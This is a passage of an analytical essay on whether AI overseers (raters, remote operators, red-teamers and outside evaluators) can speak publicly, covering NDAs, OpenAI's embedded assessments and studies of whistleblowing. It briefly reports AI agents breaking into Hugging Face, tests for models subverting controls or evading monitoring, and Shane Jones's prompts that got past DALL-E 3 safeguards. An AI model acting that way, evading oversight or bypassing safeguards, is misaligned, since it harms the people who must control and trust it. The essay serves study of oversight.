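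In March 2017 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia recalled about 1.2 million more cars in the United States. In November 2020 they agreed to penalties of up to $210 million, including $81 million in cash. A year later NHTSA awarded Kim more than $24 million, about 30 percent of the cash, which was the maximum share allowed.

Congress told the Department of Transportation to write detailed rules for the programme by the middle of 2017, but NHTSA did not publish them until December 2024. The rules, which took effect the following month, set out how to submit information and claim an award. The programme could pay people without these rules, as Kim's award shows, but an operator deciding before 2025 whether to risk a job had much less guidance.

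A remote operator whom Tesla employs directly should qualify. Waymo's own operators probably do too, since Waymo supplies the driving system and files recalls with NHTSA as a manufacturer. Working abroad does not rule out an award, as Kim's case shows. It is less clear whether someone employed by Waymo's vendor in the Philippines is a "contractor" of Waymo or only an employee of one. The purpose of the law favours including these operators, because they see the same failures as direct employees, but they would be wise to get a lawyer's opinion before relying on the law.

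Fewer people are protected from retaliation than are eligible for an award. A separate federal law forbids manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealers from punishing employees who report safety problems to their employer or to the Department of Transportation. A vendor in the Philippines is probably none of these, and American courts seldom apply such laws to jobs abroad.

The programme also gives operators little incentive to disclose what Markey could not find out. A high intervention rate is not in itself a defect, so an operator who reported one would probably receive nothing. An operator who reported that cars kept trying to pass stopped school buses would have a much better claim. Tesla's image labellers would have had no claim, because the programme does not cover privacy.

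### Which warnings led to change

| Warning | Who received it | What followed | Did publicity help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Hyundai, 2016 | NHTSA and South Korean officials | A larger recall in about seven months; penalties after four years | Perhaps, but officials already had the evidence |
| Miller, Uber, 2018 | Executives and lawyers | No known action before the death five days later | No; the email became public after Uber had changed its plans |
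| Cruise employee, 2022 | State regulator | Approval of the service within weeks; no known findings | It brought a promise to look into the letter |
| Cruise insiders, 2023 | Reporters | The chief executive largely confirmed the report within days | Yes |
| Tesla image workers, 2023 | Reporters | A lawsuit the next day; no known penalty | Yes |
| Krupski, Tesla, 2023 | Managers, then a newspaper | A data protection inquiry within days; no proven link to the recall | Yes, for the inquiry |

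Kim's is the only case with strong evidence that a warning led to action. He received an award from NHTSA, which the agency can pay only if the information led to a successful enforcement case, so his warning is linked to the penalties. It probably also contributed to the 2017 recall, but that is less certain because owners were complaining about their engines too. Kim had advantages that few overseers share. He understood the engineering, had internal documents, and could take them to an agency with clear power over the defect. The California commission also had power over Cruise, but it had only an anonymous letter to act on.

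Reporters got results faster, though usually information rather than repairs. Within days, the Cruise insiders obtained the kind of figure that seven companies later refused to give a senator, and no customer lost any privacy. But Cruise was already in crisis, and Vogt chose to answer. A company in a stronger position might have said nothing, as Tesla did when Reuters asked about the images.

Like the raters' cases, these are only the ones that became public, so they cannot show whether going to an agency or to the press usually works better. The official route can be slow. Kim waited more than five years between his trip to Washington and his award, much longer than most remote operators could wait after losing a job.

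## What red-teamers and outside evaluators may publish

Raters and remote operators usually have to break a rule to tell the public what they have seen. Outside evaluators can publish with the developer's consent, and some of the best public evidence about AI systems comes from their reports. But developers attach conditions to that consent, and a reader who doesn't know them may take a gap in a report to mean that the evaluator found nothing.

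### What testers give for access

Outside evaluators can test a model without the developer's help if anyone can download it. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a harsh evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released the weights. But testers need the developer's permission to try an unreleased model or to read a model's raw reasoning and training records, so the developer sets the terms of that access.

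METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete by themselves, said in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, unlike the other reports on METR's website. In return, OpenAI had confirmed facts about the model that METR could not have established from outside.

The contract excerpts OpenAI published that November differ on whether researchers need approval to publish. One requires written approval before any publication. Another lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from the publicly available version. A developer can fairly check a draft for secrets and factual errors, but a right to approve the whole text would also let the developer delay a report merely because it was embarrassing. No such case has come to light at OpenAI, though an evaluator whose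 contract terms are secret might not be free to mention one.

The limits on timing matter most before a release. A tester who thinks a model is too dangerous to release can tell the developer at once, but can usually tell the public only after the release, when the warning can no longer prevent it. Developers also want time to fix what testers find before it is published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the company's principles for assessors. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure follows the same idea, which works only if the time allowed for fixes is limited.

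OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it promises that payment never depends on the results. That removes the most direct incentive to write a favourable report, but the company can still decide not to invite a tester again. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 before its release, said in 2023 that he had taken his worries about the model's weak safeguards to a member of OpenAI's board. By his account, the company then dropped him from the testing programme because he had discussed the model with outsiders. Those discussions may have broken his agreement, but other testers who heard the story could reasonably conclude that raising concerns above the project team was risky.

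Individual red-teamers generally have the least freedom. OpenAI told applicants to its red-teaming network that they could keep publishing their own research, but not their confidential work for the company. The public mostly learns of such work from system cards, the safety documents OpenAI publishes with its models. OpenAI has also asked specialists to try out biological scenarios and score how much a model would help a novice, and reported the results in the system cards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. A specialist who thought the summary was too mild might need the company's permission to explain why. Several people who had tested GPT-4 nevertheless described their work to the Financial Times a month after its release.

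Government institutes have more standing than private evaluators but not necessarily more power. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as voluntary, so OpenAI could presumably end them. An institute can warn ministers and officials confidentially, which a private evaluator may not be free to do. Its public reports can be vaguer. In May 2024 AISI reported that the safeguards of five leading models were highly vulnerable to basic attacks, but it identified the models only by colours, so readers could not tell which products were vulnerable.

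### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company on 12 September 2026, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI announced a first phase with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models.

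Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team plans two public reports. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

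Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, which runs for six weeks from early December. Transluce accepts no payment for it. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Transluce controls the text of its report and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI declined. But it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent part of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

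| Tester | Who sees the text first | What may stay out | May the tester explain the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators under OpenAI's 2025 contracts | OpenAI, which often has to approve it | Outputs of unreleased models and other confidential information | With OpenAI's permission |
| Apollo Research, 2026 | OpenAI, which may request redactions | Confidential evidence; employees' statements that nobody has confirmed | Yes |
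| Transluce, 2026 | OpenAI, which may request redactions | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Yes, including refused requests for access |
| Government institutes | No general rule is public | Sometimes the names of the models | Unclear |
| Individual red-teamers | Often the developer, which writes the summary | Whatever the NDA covers | Usually only with permission |

The right to explain the limits, which Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency", is the biggest improvement on the 2025 contracts. An evaluator who can write "OpenAI would not let us check this" gives readers a reason to be suspicious and OpenAI a reason to allow the check, without revealing any company secrets.

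It is less clear who makes the final decision on redactions. Both evaluators write that OpenAI may "request" them, while NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes publication as coming after OpenAI's redactions. Transluce can take a dispute to the company's executives and then to the committee. That is better than no appeal, but the executives and committee members all have a duty to OpenAI or its parent foundation.

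The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a serious gap in what the public can learn. A model can do damage before it is sold, for instance if the company's own researchers rely on it to write code or monitor other models. The committee would learn of the problem, but outsiders might learn only that Transluce had been unable to publish something. OpenAI could close most of this gap by letting evaluators report on such models after a fixed delay.

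Evaluators' contact with employees is also limited. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, so a junior engineer could not quietly tip off an evaluator under this arrangement. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, which is a fair point. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

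EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo thought the access OpenAI gave it was too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo criticized OpenAI publicly while the pilot was still running, which suggests that it has a real right to describe the conditions it works under.

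Evaluators still depend on developers to invite them back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. So Transluce may be writing a critical report about OpenAI while negotiating with it for better access. A long agreement signed in advance, which the developer could end only for a stated cause, would reduce the pressure this puts on evaluators.

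### Conclusions without the evidence

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Anthropic had given METR internal data on how fast its models were improving. METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

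Readers can still learn a good deal from such a report. METR's staff saw the data and published a number under their own names, which is much more than the public would have had from Anthropic alone. Readers also know that METR disagreed with the company and that the published evidence is weaker than the evidence behind the conclusion. According to NPR, the report prompted concern about how close companies are to building more powerful models autonomously, and some people called for new regulation.

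The reader cannot check the reasoning, though. If the models had improved faster mainly because Anthropic had bought more chips, an outside economist with the full data might notice, but one with only the redacted report would have to trust that METR had considered it. Other researchers also cannot repeat the calculation with a different set of tasks.

A common test of a tester's independence, whether the conclusion hurts the company that gave the access, doesn't help much here. Rapid acceleration alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, but it could please investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR's criticism of the August risk report is better evidence of its independence, because a company would hardly want an evaluator to call its safety reporting inaccurate.

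Financial auditors also publish a conclusion while keeping their working papers private, and investors rely on that conclusion. But auditors follow common standards, investors can sometimes sue them, and in the United States a regulator inspects their working papers. AI evaluators have few of these safeguards, so a conclusion they publish without its evidence deserves less trust than a clean audit opinion, however good their staff are.

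Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up its research might help a rival do the same. But this is a much better reason to hide a technique than to hide an overall figure. A company with that worry could let a second evaluator read the full evidence and publish only whether it agreed. It could also set a date for releasing the redacted material, because a research method from 2026 may be worth little to competitors by 2028.

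Narrow claims also make redacted reports more useful. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute them in public reports. One of the claims in its OpenAI pilot is that models have not attempted to subvert their controls during internal use. If OpenAI removed the transcripts, readers would still learn something definite from "We found three attempts", but almost nothing from a general statement that the company manages such risks well.

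Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had reached its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. That may be compatible with METR's findings, since the threshold and METR's estimate measure somewhat different things. Readers would need the evidence that Anthropic took out to compare the two.

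### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch's (2026) article with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, notes that one of the four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to form internal safety teams.

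The accord does not appear to give the auditors any right to publish. A company could probably satisfy the accord by hiring a firm that reports only to its board. The accord is also a voluntary agreement between the companies and the government, so even if it did promise publication, an auditor would have little chance of enforcing that promise unless its own contract included it.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as a way to keep its commitments under the accord. He finds this plausible but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. If OpenAI's terms go unchallenged, other companies may copy them. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due, so the first contracts may include little about what the auditors should check.

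Auditors who cannot publish would still be useful. A director who reads that the company's monitoring doesn't work may have it fixed, and would find it hard to claim ignorance later. But the accord was partly a response to public fear of AI, and a confidential audit can't help the public judge whether that fear is justified.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Good terms for an evaluator are of limited use if employees are afraid to talk to it. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had also worked on that investigation. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

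OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work required. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

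Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. After he met with the head of safety, a guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He did not claim that OpenAI objected to every contact with METR, and it might have objected to something specific that he passed on.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which says that board members and senior executives knew of this work and that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. According to Koch, Balesni says the reason he was given was that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Removing details shows care, but an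 employee and a company can still disagree about which details are sensitive.

In Wang's case, by contrast, the company had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to act, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. If that account is complete, dismissal looks very harsh and would have nothing to do with what evaluators may learn. OpenAI has referred to a pattern of violations, which suggests it thinks there is more to the case, but it has not said what.

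The letter went to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. In it, Korbak and colleagues denied leaking information for a September article in The Information about an OpenAI technique that might make models harder to monitor. They mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they said nobody had raised with them. They warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and said they feared OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

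OpenAI said in a statement the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's claim that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information".

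The two sides contradict each other most directly over whether the rules were clear. The letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and says the company was developing its internal policies "in real time". If so, Korbak could have broken a rule that nobody had explained to him, or followed a practice that managers accepted in August and punished in October. But a company also most needs people to ask before sharing anything during an unusual investigation, since records of a break-in could reveal weaknesses that others might exploit.

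Outsiders do not know what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, which policies covered it, or whether a manager had approved. OpenAI has published neither the policies nor the findings of its investigation. It may have good reasons to keep quiet, such as the former employees' privacy or the prospect of a lawsuit, but its silence makes the charge impossible to check. It would help to know whether OpenAI ignored similar conduct by people who worked on products rather than safety.

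A retaliation claim could be difficult, because SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators and OpenAI might argue that Korbak was only doing his job. An employee in the same position would be safer with written permission that named the evaluator and the kinds of information they could share.

Later events eased some of the concerns raised in the letter. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, one of the four organisations it announced in November. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. But none of the four got the access Altman had promised in September. NPR reported that Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have publicly given a more specific reason for the dismissals.

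### One alarm that held up and one that didn't

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. In December 2023 he reported a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model that Copilot Designer uses. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. When he got no answer, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn. He says Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete it, and he did. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general. OpenAI denied that his method bypassed its safety systems.

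On 6 March 2024 Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board, and CNBC published his account. He had found that, in an app rated suitable for everyone, the phrase "car accident" could produce sexualised pictures of women beside wrecked cars, and "pro-choice" could produce demons menacing infants. CNBC's reporters got similar images. Within days Microsoft blocked several of the prompts, though CNBC found that others still worked.

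Jones had warned privately for three months, and the visible changes came only after the publicity. He was right about what the product generated, and he revealed little that an ordinary user could not have discovered. People can still disagree about how harmful the pictures were and whether Microsoft should have withdrawn the product, as he wanted.

Blake Lemoine worked in Google's responsible AI organisation and began testing LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, for hateful and discriminatory language in 2021. He came to believe it was sentient, and in April 2022 he sent executives a document arguing this. They looked into the claim and rejected it. In June Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. He then published a transcript and told his story to The Washington Post. Google fired him in July, calling his claims "wholly unfounded".

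Few experts supported Lemoine. The transcript combined several sessions, and in one question he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient. A model that continues text plausibly will often produce answers that fit such a premise. The researcher Janelle Shane illustrated this by interviewing OpenAI's GPT-3 about being a squirrel, and it readily answered in character.

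Lemoine and the evaluator in Arkansas both seem to have reported the outputs accurately. Lemoine drew the wrong conclusion from them, and the evaluator may have misjudged the ginkgo answer. Testers spend their days looking at outputs, so they are usually good witnesses to what a system does, but they have no special authority on whether it has a mind or how its outputs affect patients or society.

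Lemoine's false alarm misled some readers, took up Google's time, and may have made it easier to dismiss the next worried engineer. It also revealed conversations that Google considered confidential, though the company had announced LaMDA a year earlier. But it did not expose users' secrets or a method of attack, and because he published the transcript, outside experts could explain within days why it did not support his claim. If he had published only his conclusion, as evaluators sometimes must, readers would have had to choose between his word and Google's.

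Suppressing an alarm like Jones's would have done more harm, because people, including children, would have kept seeing the images while Microsoft knew about them. Two cases can't establish how often testers are right, but they suggest that a mistaken alarm does the least damage when others can check it quickly. Anyone could try Jones's prompts, but almost nobody outside Google had access to LaMDA. An independent evaluator with access could have prompted LaMDA to explain why it was not sentient and shown readers how readily its answers matched that premise.

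## Whether freedom to speak makes oversight better

The known disclosures can't show whether AI systems would be safer if more overseers could speak publicly. Studies of similar questions in other industries help, though none of them is about people who oversee AI.

Freedom to speak could improve oversight. A manager who receives a report of a dangerous answer may have to choose between delaying a product and hoping that nobody outside notices. Ignoring the report is riskier if the person who wrote it can eventually tell the public. Overseers may also search harder, since a rater who expects nobody to act on a warning has little reason to spend ten unpaid minutes checking a drug dose. Once a claim is public, other people can also test it, as CNBC's reporters did with Shane Jones's prompts.

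Freedom to speak could also make oversight worse. A company that worries about what testers will publish may give them a finished model instead of an early one, or a summary instead of transcripts. Its engineers may stop putting their doubts in writing, which leaves less for a tester or a later investigator to find. Publicity can reward exaggeration. An overseer who says a model is plotting against its makers will probably get more attention than one who says it gets 4% of drug doses wrong, even if only the second claim is true.

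All of these effects are plausible, so what matters is how large they are.

### What workers posted after states limited NDAs

The best evidence that NDAs silence people comes from three American states that stopped employers from using them to hide unlawful conduct at work. California's law took effect in January 2019, New Jersey's that March and Illinois's in January 2020. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studied 3.65 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers from one to five stars.

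Simply comparing reviews from before and after the laws would have been misleading, because the same states passed other laws against harassment at about the same time. The economists therefore also compared industries. About 41% of construction workers had signed an NDA, compared with 70% of those in professional, scientific and technical services. If NDAs had been holding back criticism, ratings should have fallen most in the industries that used NDAs most, and only in the states that changed the law.

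Ratings did fall, by about 0.16 stars, or 5%, in an industry with average use of NDAs. Reviewers wrote about 8% more on their employers' faults and no more on their good points. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that in the final version of the study, published that year, ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%.

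In the 2022 version, the laws raised mentions of harassment by 22%, but fewer than 2% of reviews mentioned harassment to begin with, so this was an increase of about four reviews per thousand.

Two less prominent results may matter more for AI. Among people who had posted several reviews, Sockin and colleagues found that the laws lowered the same person's ratings by about 11%. Some of these people had apparently been softening their reviews rather than keeping quiet. An evaluator who hopes for another invitation from a developer might do the same. Critical reviewers also became 23% less likely to hide their job titles. An overseer who feels safe enough to state their job is easier to believe and to question than an anonymous one such as the Cruise employee who wrote to California's regulator.

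More criticism is useful only if it is true, and the economists could not check whether individual reviews were. The Upjohn Institute reports that the fall was concentrated among employers that already had low ratings, which fits honest criticism better than a general trend of complaining. Sexual harassment charges filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also rose by 26%. That figure is weaker evidence because the commission's data could not be split by industry, and the #MeToo movement was encouraging people to file charges anyway.

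*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after states weakened NDAs about misconduct, companies received more press coverage and the articles became more negative. Share prices also reacted more strongly to the articles, which suggests that they gave investors new information. But the extra coverage went mainly to companies with large workforces that were already prominent in the media. If AI followed the same pattern, the public would learn more about Google but little more about the subcontractor that employs its raters.

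These laws mostly freed people to describe how an employer had treated them or their colleagues. People who have been harassed know what happened to them, while a rater may be wrong about whether ginkgo helps a movement disorder. Posting a Glassdoor review is also anonymous and takes a few minutes. A similar law for AI failures would probably lead overseers to say more, but nobody can predict from the Glassdoor figures how much more they would say or how much of it would be right.

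### Whether workplaces became safer

More speech would not necessarily improve oversight. Cheng, Li and Yang's *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* found one sign of a practical effect. In states that limited NDAs, whistleblowers prompted more inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency.

In *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, DeHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared recorded injuries at companies' sites in the thirteen states that limited NDAs between 2018 and 2020 with those at the same companies' sites elsewhere. Injuries fell by about 6% in the states that limited NDAs. The economists suggest that employers had more reason to fix problems once job seekers could hear about them, which is close to the argument that openness makes managers act.

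The improvement may be smaller than 6%. Hours worked also fell by about 4%, so injuries per hour fell by only two or three percent. Employers record these injuries themselves, and the pandemic disrupted work soon after many of the laws took effect. The paper is an early draft, and its results are encouraging but not conclusive.

Public criticism can also take the place of an official complaint. DeHaan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Koenraadt and others, who found that Glassdoor reviews about safety led to fewer inspections prompted by whistleblowers, although employers had not made their workplaces safer. Perhaps some workers felt they had done their part by posting, or regulators assumed publicity would solve the problem. An AI overseer might likewise post about a dangerous chatbot and never write to a regulator.

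Discouraging workers from complaining seems to do harm. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, a working paper on immigrants in the United States, finds that it makes workplaces less safe. Raters who can lose their work without explanation may be in a similar position, although they usually risk a job rather than deportation.

Workplace injuries are much easier to study than AI failures. Employers have to count injuries, and an injured worker usually knows what happened. No agency keeps a comparable count of AI failures, and someone who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was bad.

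### How companies might respond

Companies say they would show testers less without confidentiality. *Do NDAs Help to Sell Ideas?*, a study of an online marketplace for digital startups, offers some indirect support. Sellers who made potential buyers sign an NDA were 24% more likely to share their profit and loss statements, but they also received 29% fewer bids. Developers that insist on strict confidentiality terms may likewise show evaluators more but find fewer who will accept the terms.

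The figures don't prove that NDAs caused the extra disclosure, since sellers with detailed accounts may be more likely to ask for an NDA. They also apply mainly to outside evaluators, because a developer can't withhold its chatbot's answers from the people it needs to rate them.

If raters were free to speak publicly, an AI company could employ fewer of them or choose them differently. Chen, Ma and Zhang, in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, studied more than 50,000 American startups and found that they hired about 8% fewer women after states weakened NDAs in harassment cases. The drop was largest for junior women, who are more likely to be harassed. Some employers apparently avoided the people they thought most likely to bring a complaint. The startups also promoted more women and lost more male managers, so the laws seem to have helped some women and hurt others.

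An AI company could respond to freer speech by hiring testers known for discretion, or by giving more of the testing to other AI systems. This would be very hard to police. A red-teamer who was never hired can't easily show that the company was avoiding critics.

Companies might also publish less themselves. *When Public Signals Backfire*, which combines a theoretical model with a laboratory experiment, found that people disclosed less of what they knew when a public signal already made them look good. If testers were free to praise a new AI system, a developer with mixed results might publish nothing and let the praise stand. In the theoretical model, the public loses most when the signal is only partly reliable, as a tester's judgment would be after twelve hours with a system.

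It is harder to say whether engineers would write less down. Friebel, Jia and colleagues (2023) argue in *Workplace Harassment Risk, Non-disclosure Agreements, and Information Flow* that coworkers shared more information after states limited NDAs about harassment. Their evidence is indirect. Executives' legal trades in their own companies' shares became rarer and more profitable, which could mean the executives were better informed. The researchers suggest that people talk more freely when they feel safer from harassment. But engineers who fear that their emails will end up in a newspaper have a different worry, and nobody seems to have measured its effect at an AI company.

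### Who discovers fraud

Research on corporate fraud gives some idea of who finds hidden problems. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examined frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, and the media and auditors 14% each. The SEC, which most people would expect to find securities fraud, revealed 6%.

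These figures are a good reason not to rely only on the outside auditors that AI companies have promised to hire. Auditors had access to the accounts and a duty to check them, yet employees and journalists together revealed more than twice as many frauds. AI also has few specialised regulators who could do what industry regulators did in these fraud cases. However, the study covers only frauds that somebody discovered, so it can't show how many each group missed.

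When a company defrauds the American government, a person who brings the evidence to court can receive part of what the government recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards helped expose fraud without increasing frivolous lawsuits. Otherwise, they wrote, employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing" (quoted in Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?*, 2010).

This should somewhat reassure people who fear that encouraging overseers to speak would produce many dramatic claims. But unlike a social media post, a fraud claim has to hold up in court before anyone is paid. The summary of the 2009 version of Dyck and colleagues' paper adds that reputation was generally a weak motive, except for journalists in large cases. If reporters gain most from big stories, an overseer who finds a modest but real fault may be tempted to exaggerate it.

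Fraud is also illegal by definition and tends to leave records. An AI system can be dangerous without anyone breaking the law, and honest experts may disagree about whether it is dangerous.

### Reports inside the company

A company that receives many internal complaints could still be well run. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports that employees made through internal systems at more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, the data came from NAVEX, a company that sells such systems. Companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits and received fewer and smaller government fines.

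The likely explanation is that managers heard about problems early enough to deal with them. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines* quotes the researchers' finding that fast-growing companies and those with weak governance used their reporting systems less. Leading AI developers have grown very quickly, so a low number of internal reports at one of them would be poor evidence that its staff had no concerns.

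This research supports good internal channels more directly than it supports public speech. It doesn't show whether the option of going to a newspaper makes people use a hotline more, or makes managers take their reports more seriously. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory study of what happens when companies punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, gives some reason to think that pressure on managers matters. An AI company that has an excellent reporting form but is unwilling to delay a release might have the same problem.

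Welch told Financial Advisor, in *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right*, that he would like companies to make their internal reports public, but he doubted it would ever happen. Publishing even the number of reports could help outsiders notice a reporting channel that nobody uses. But readers may take a high number as a sign of danger, which would give managers a reason to discourage reports.

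### Aviation's confidential reports

People who favour confidentiality often point to aviation, where workers can admit mistakes in confidence. NASA, which runs the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), says the system has collected more than two million reports since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators can all use it.

The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching an airport near Washington. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain weeks earlier but, according to AVweb's *ASRS*, airlines had no way to pass such information to one another. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, pays for the system and grants the immunity. NASA runs it because pilots would be less likely to confess to the agency that can punish them.

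If a pilot misreads an instruction and flies at the wrong altitude, the pilot can send NASA a report. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the people or companies involved. NASA then shares the anonymous account with the rest of the industry and adds many such accounts to a public database. It can also send an alert if the report describes a continuing danger, such as a confusing chart.

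In return, the FAA promises not to use the pilot's report in enforcement, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, it can still record a violation but will usually waive the penalty. According to NASA, the main conditions for the waiver are that the pilot did not break the rule deliberately and had no violation in the previous five years. The pilot also has to file within ten days, as Flying notes.

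The reporting system's record is good evidence that protecting people's identities helps make them candid. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality, and it would be hard to explain two million voluntary reports if aviation workers didn't trust it. But the number of reports doesn't measure how many mistakes people still hide. We also can't use it to separate the effect of confidentiality from that of immunity, which gives a pilot who worries about losing a licence a selfish reason to report.

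More importantly, the aviation system publishes what happened and hides who reported it, whereas a typical NDA hides what happened and does nothing to protect the worker from the employer. A developer that cited aviation as a reason to keep its testers' findings from the public would be leaving out the fact that the system publishes what people report.

The aviation example has limits for supporters of openness too. NASA (2021) states that ASRS is neither a whistleblowing system nor a way to hold anyone accountable. Because analysts remove company names, a passenger can't use the reports to find out which airline is the most careless. That information comes from other institutions, including federal accident investigators, who publish reports that name the airline. Aviation workers can be candid in confidence partly because someone else investigates publicly when an aircraft crashes.

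Remote operators of driverless cars could use a similar system almost unchanged. Their mistakes are often inadvertent, several companies face the same problems, and a federal agency already regulates the vehicles. If both employers and the government promised not to punish honest reports, an operator who gave a car wrong information about a school bus could report the mistake without fear of losing the right to work. However, there are few fleets, so a description of the car's behaviour might reveal the company.

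The comparison fits less well for a red-teamer who thinks managers ignored a danger. Removing the developer's name would protect the managers as well as the red-teamer, and the public would not know which model to avoid. Immunity from a regulator would also be of little value to the red-teamer, who has no mistake to confess and needs protection from the employer instead.

### How many AI workers stay silent

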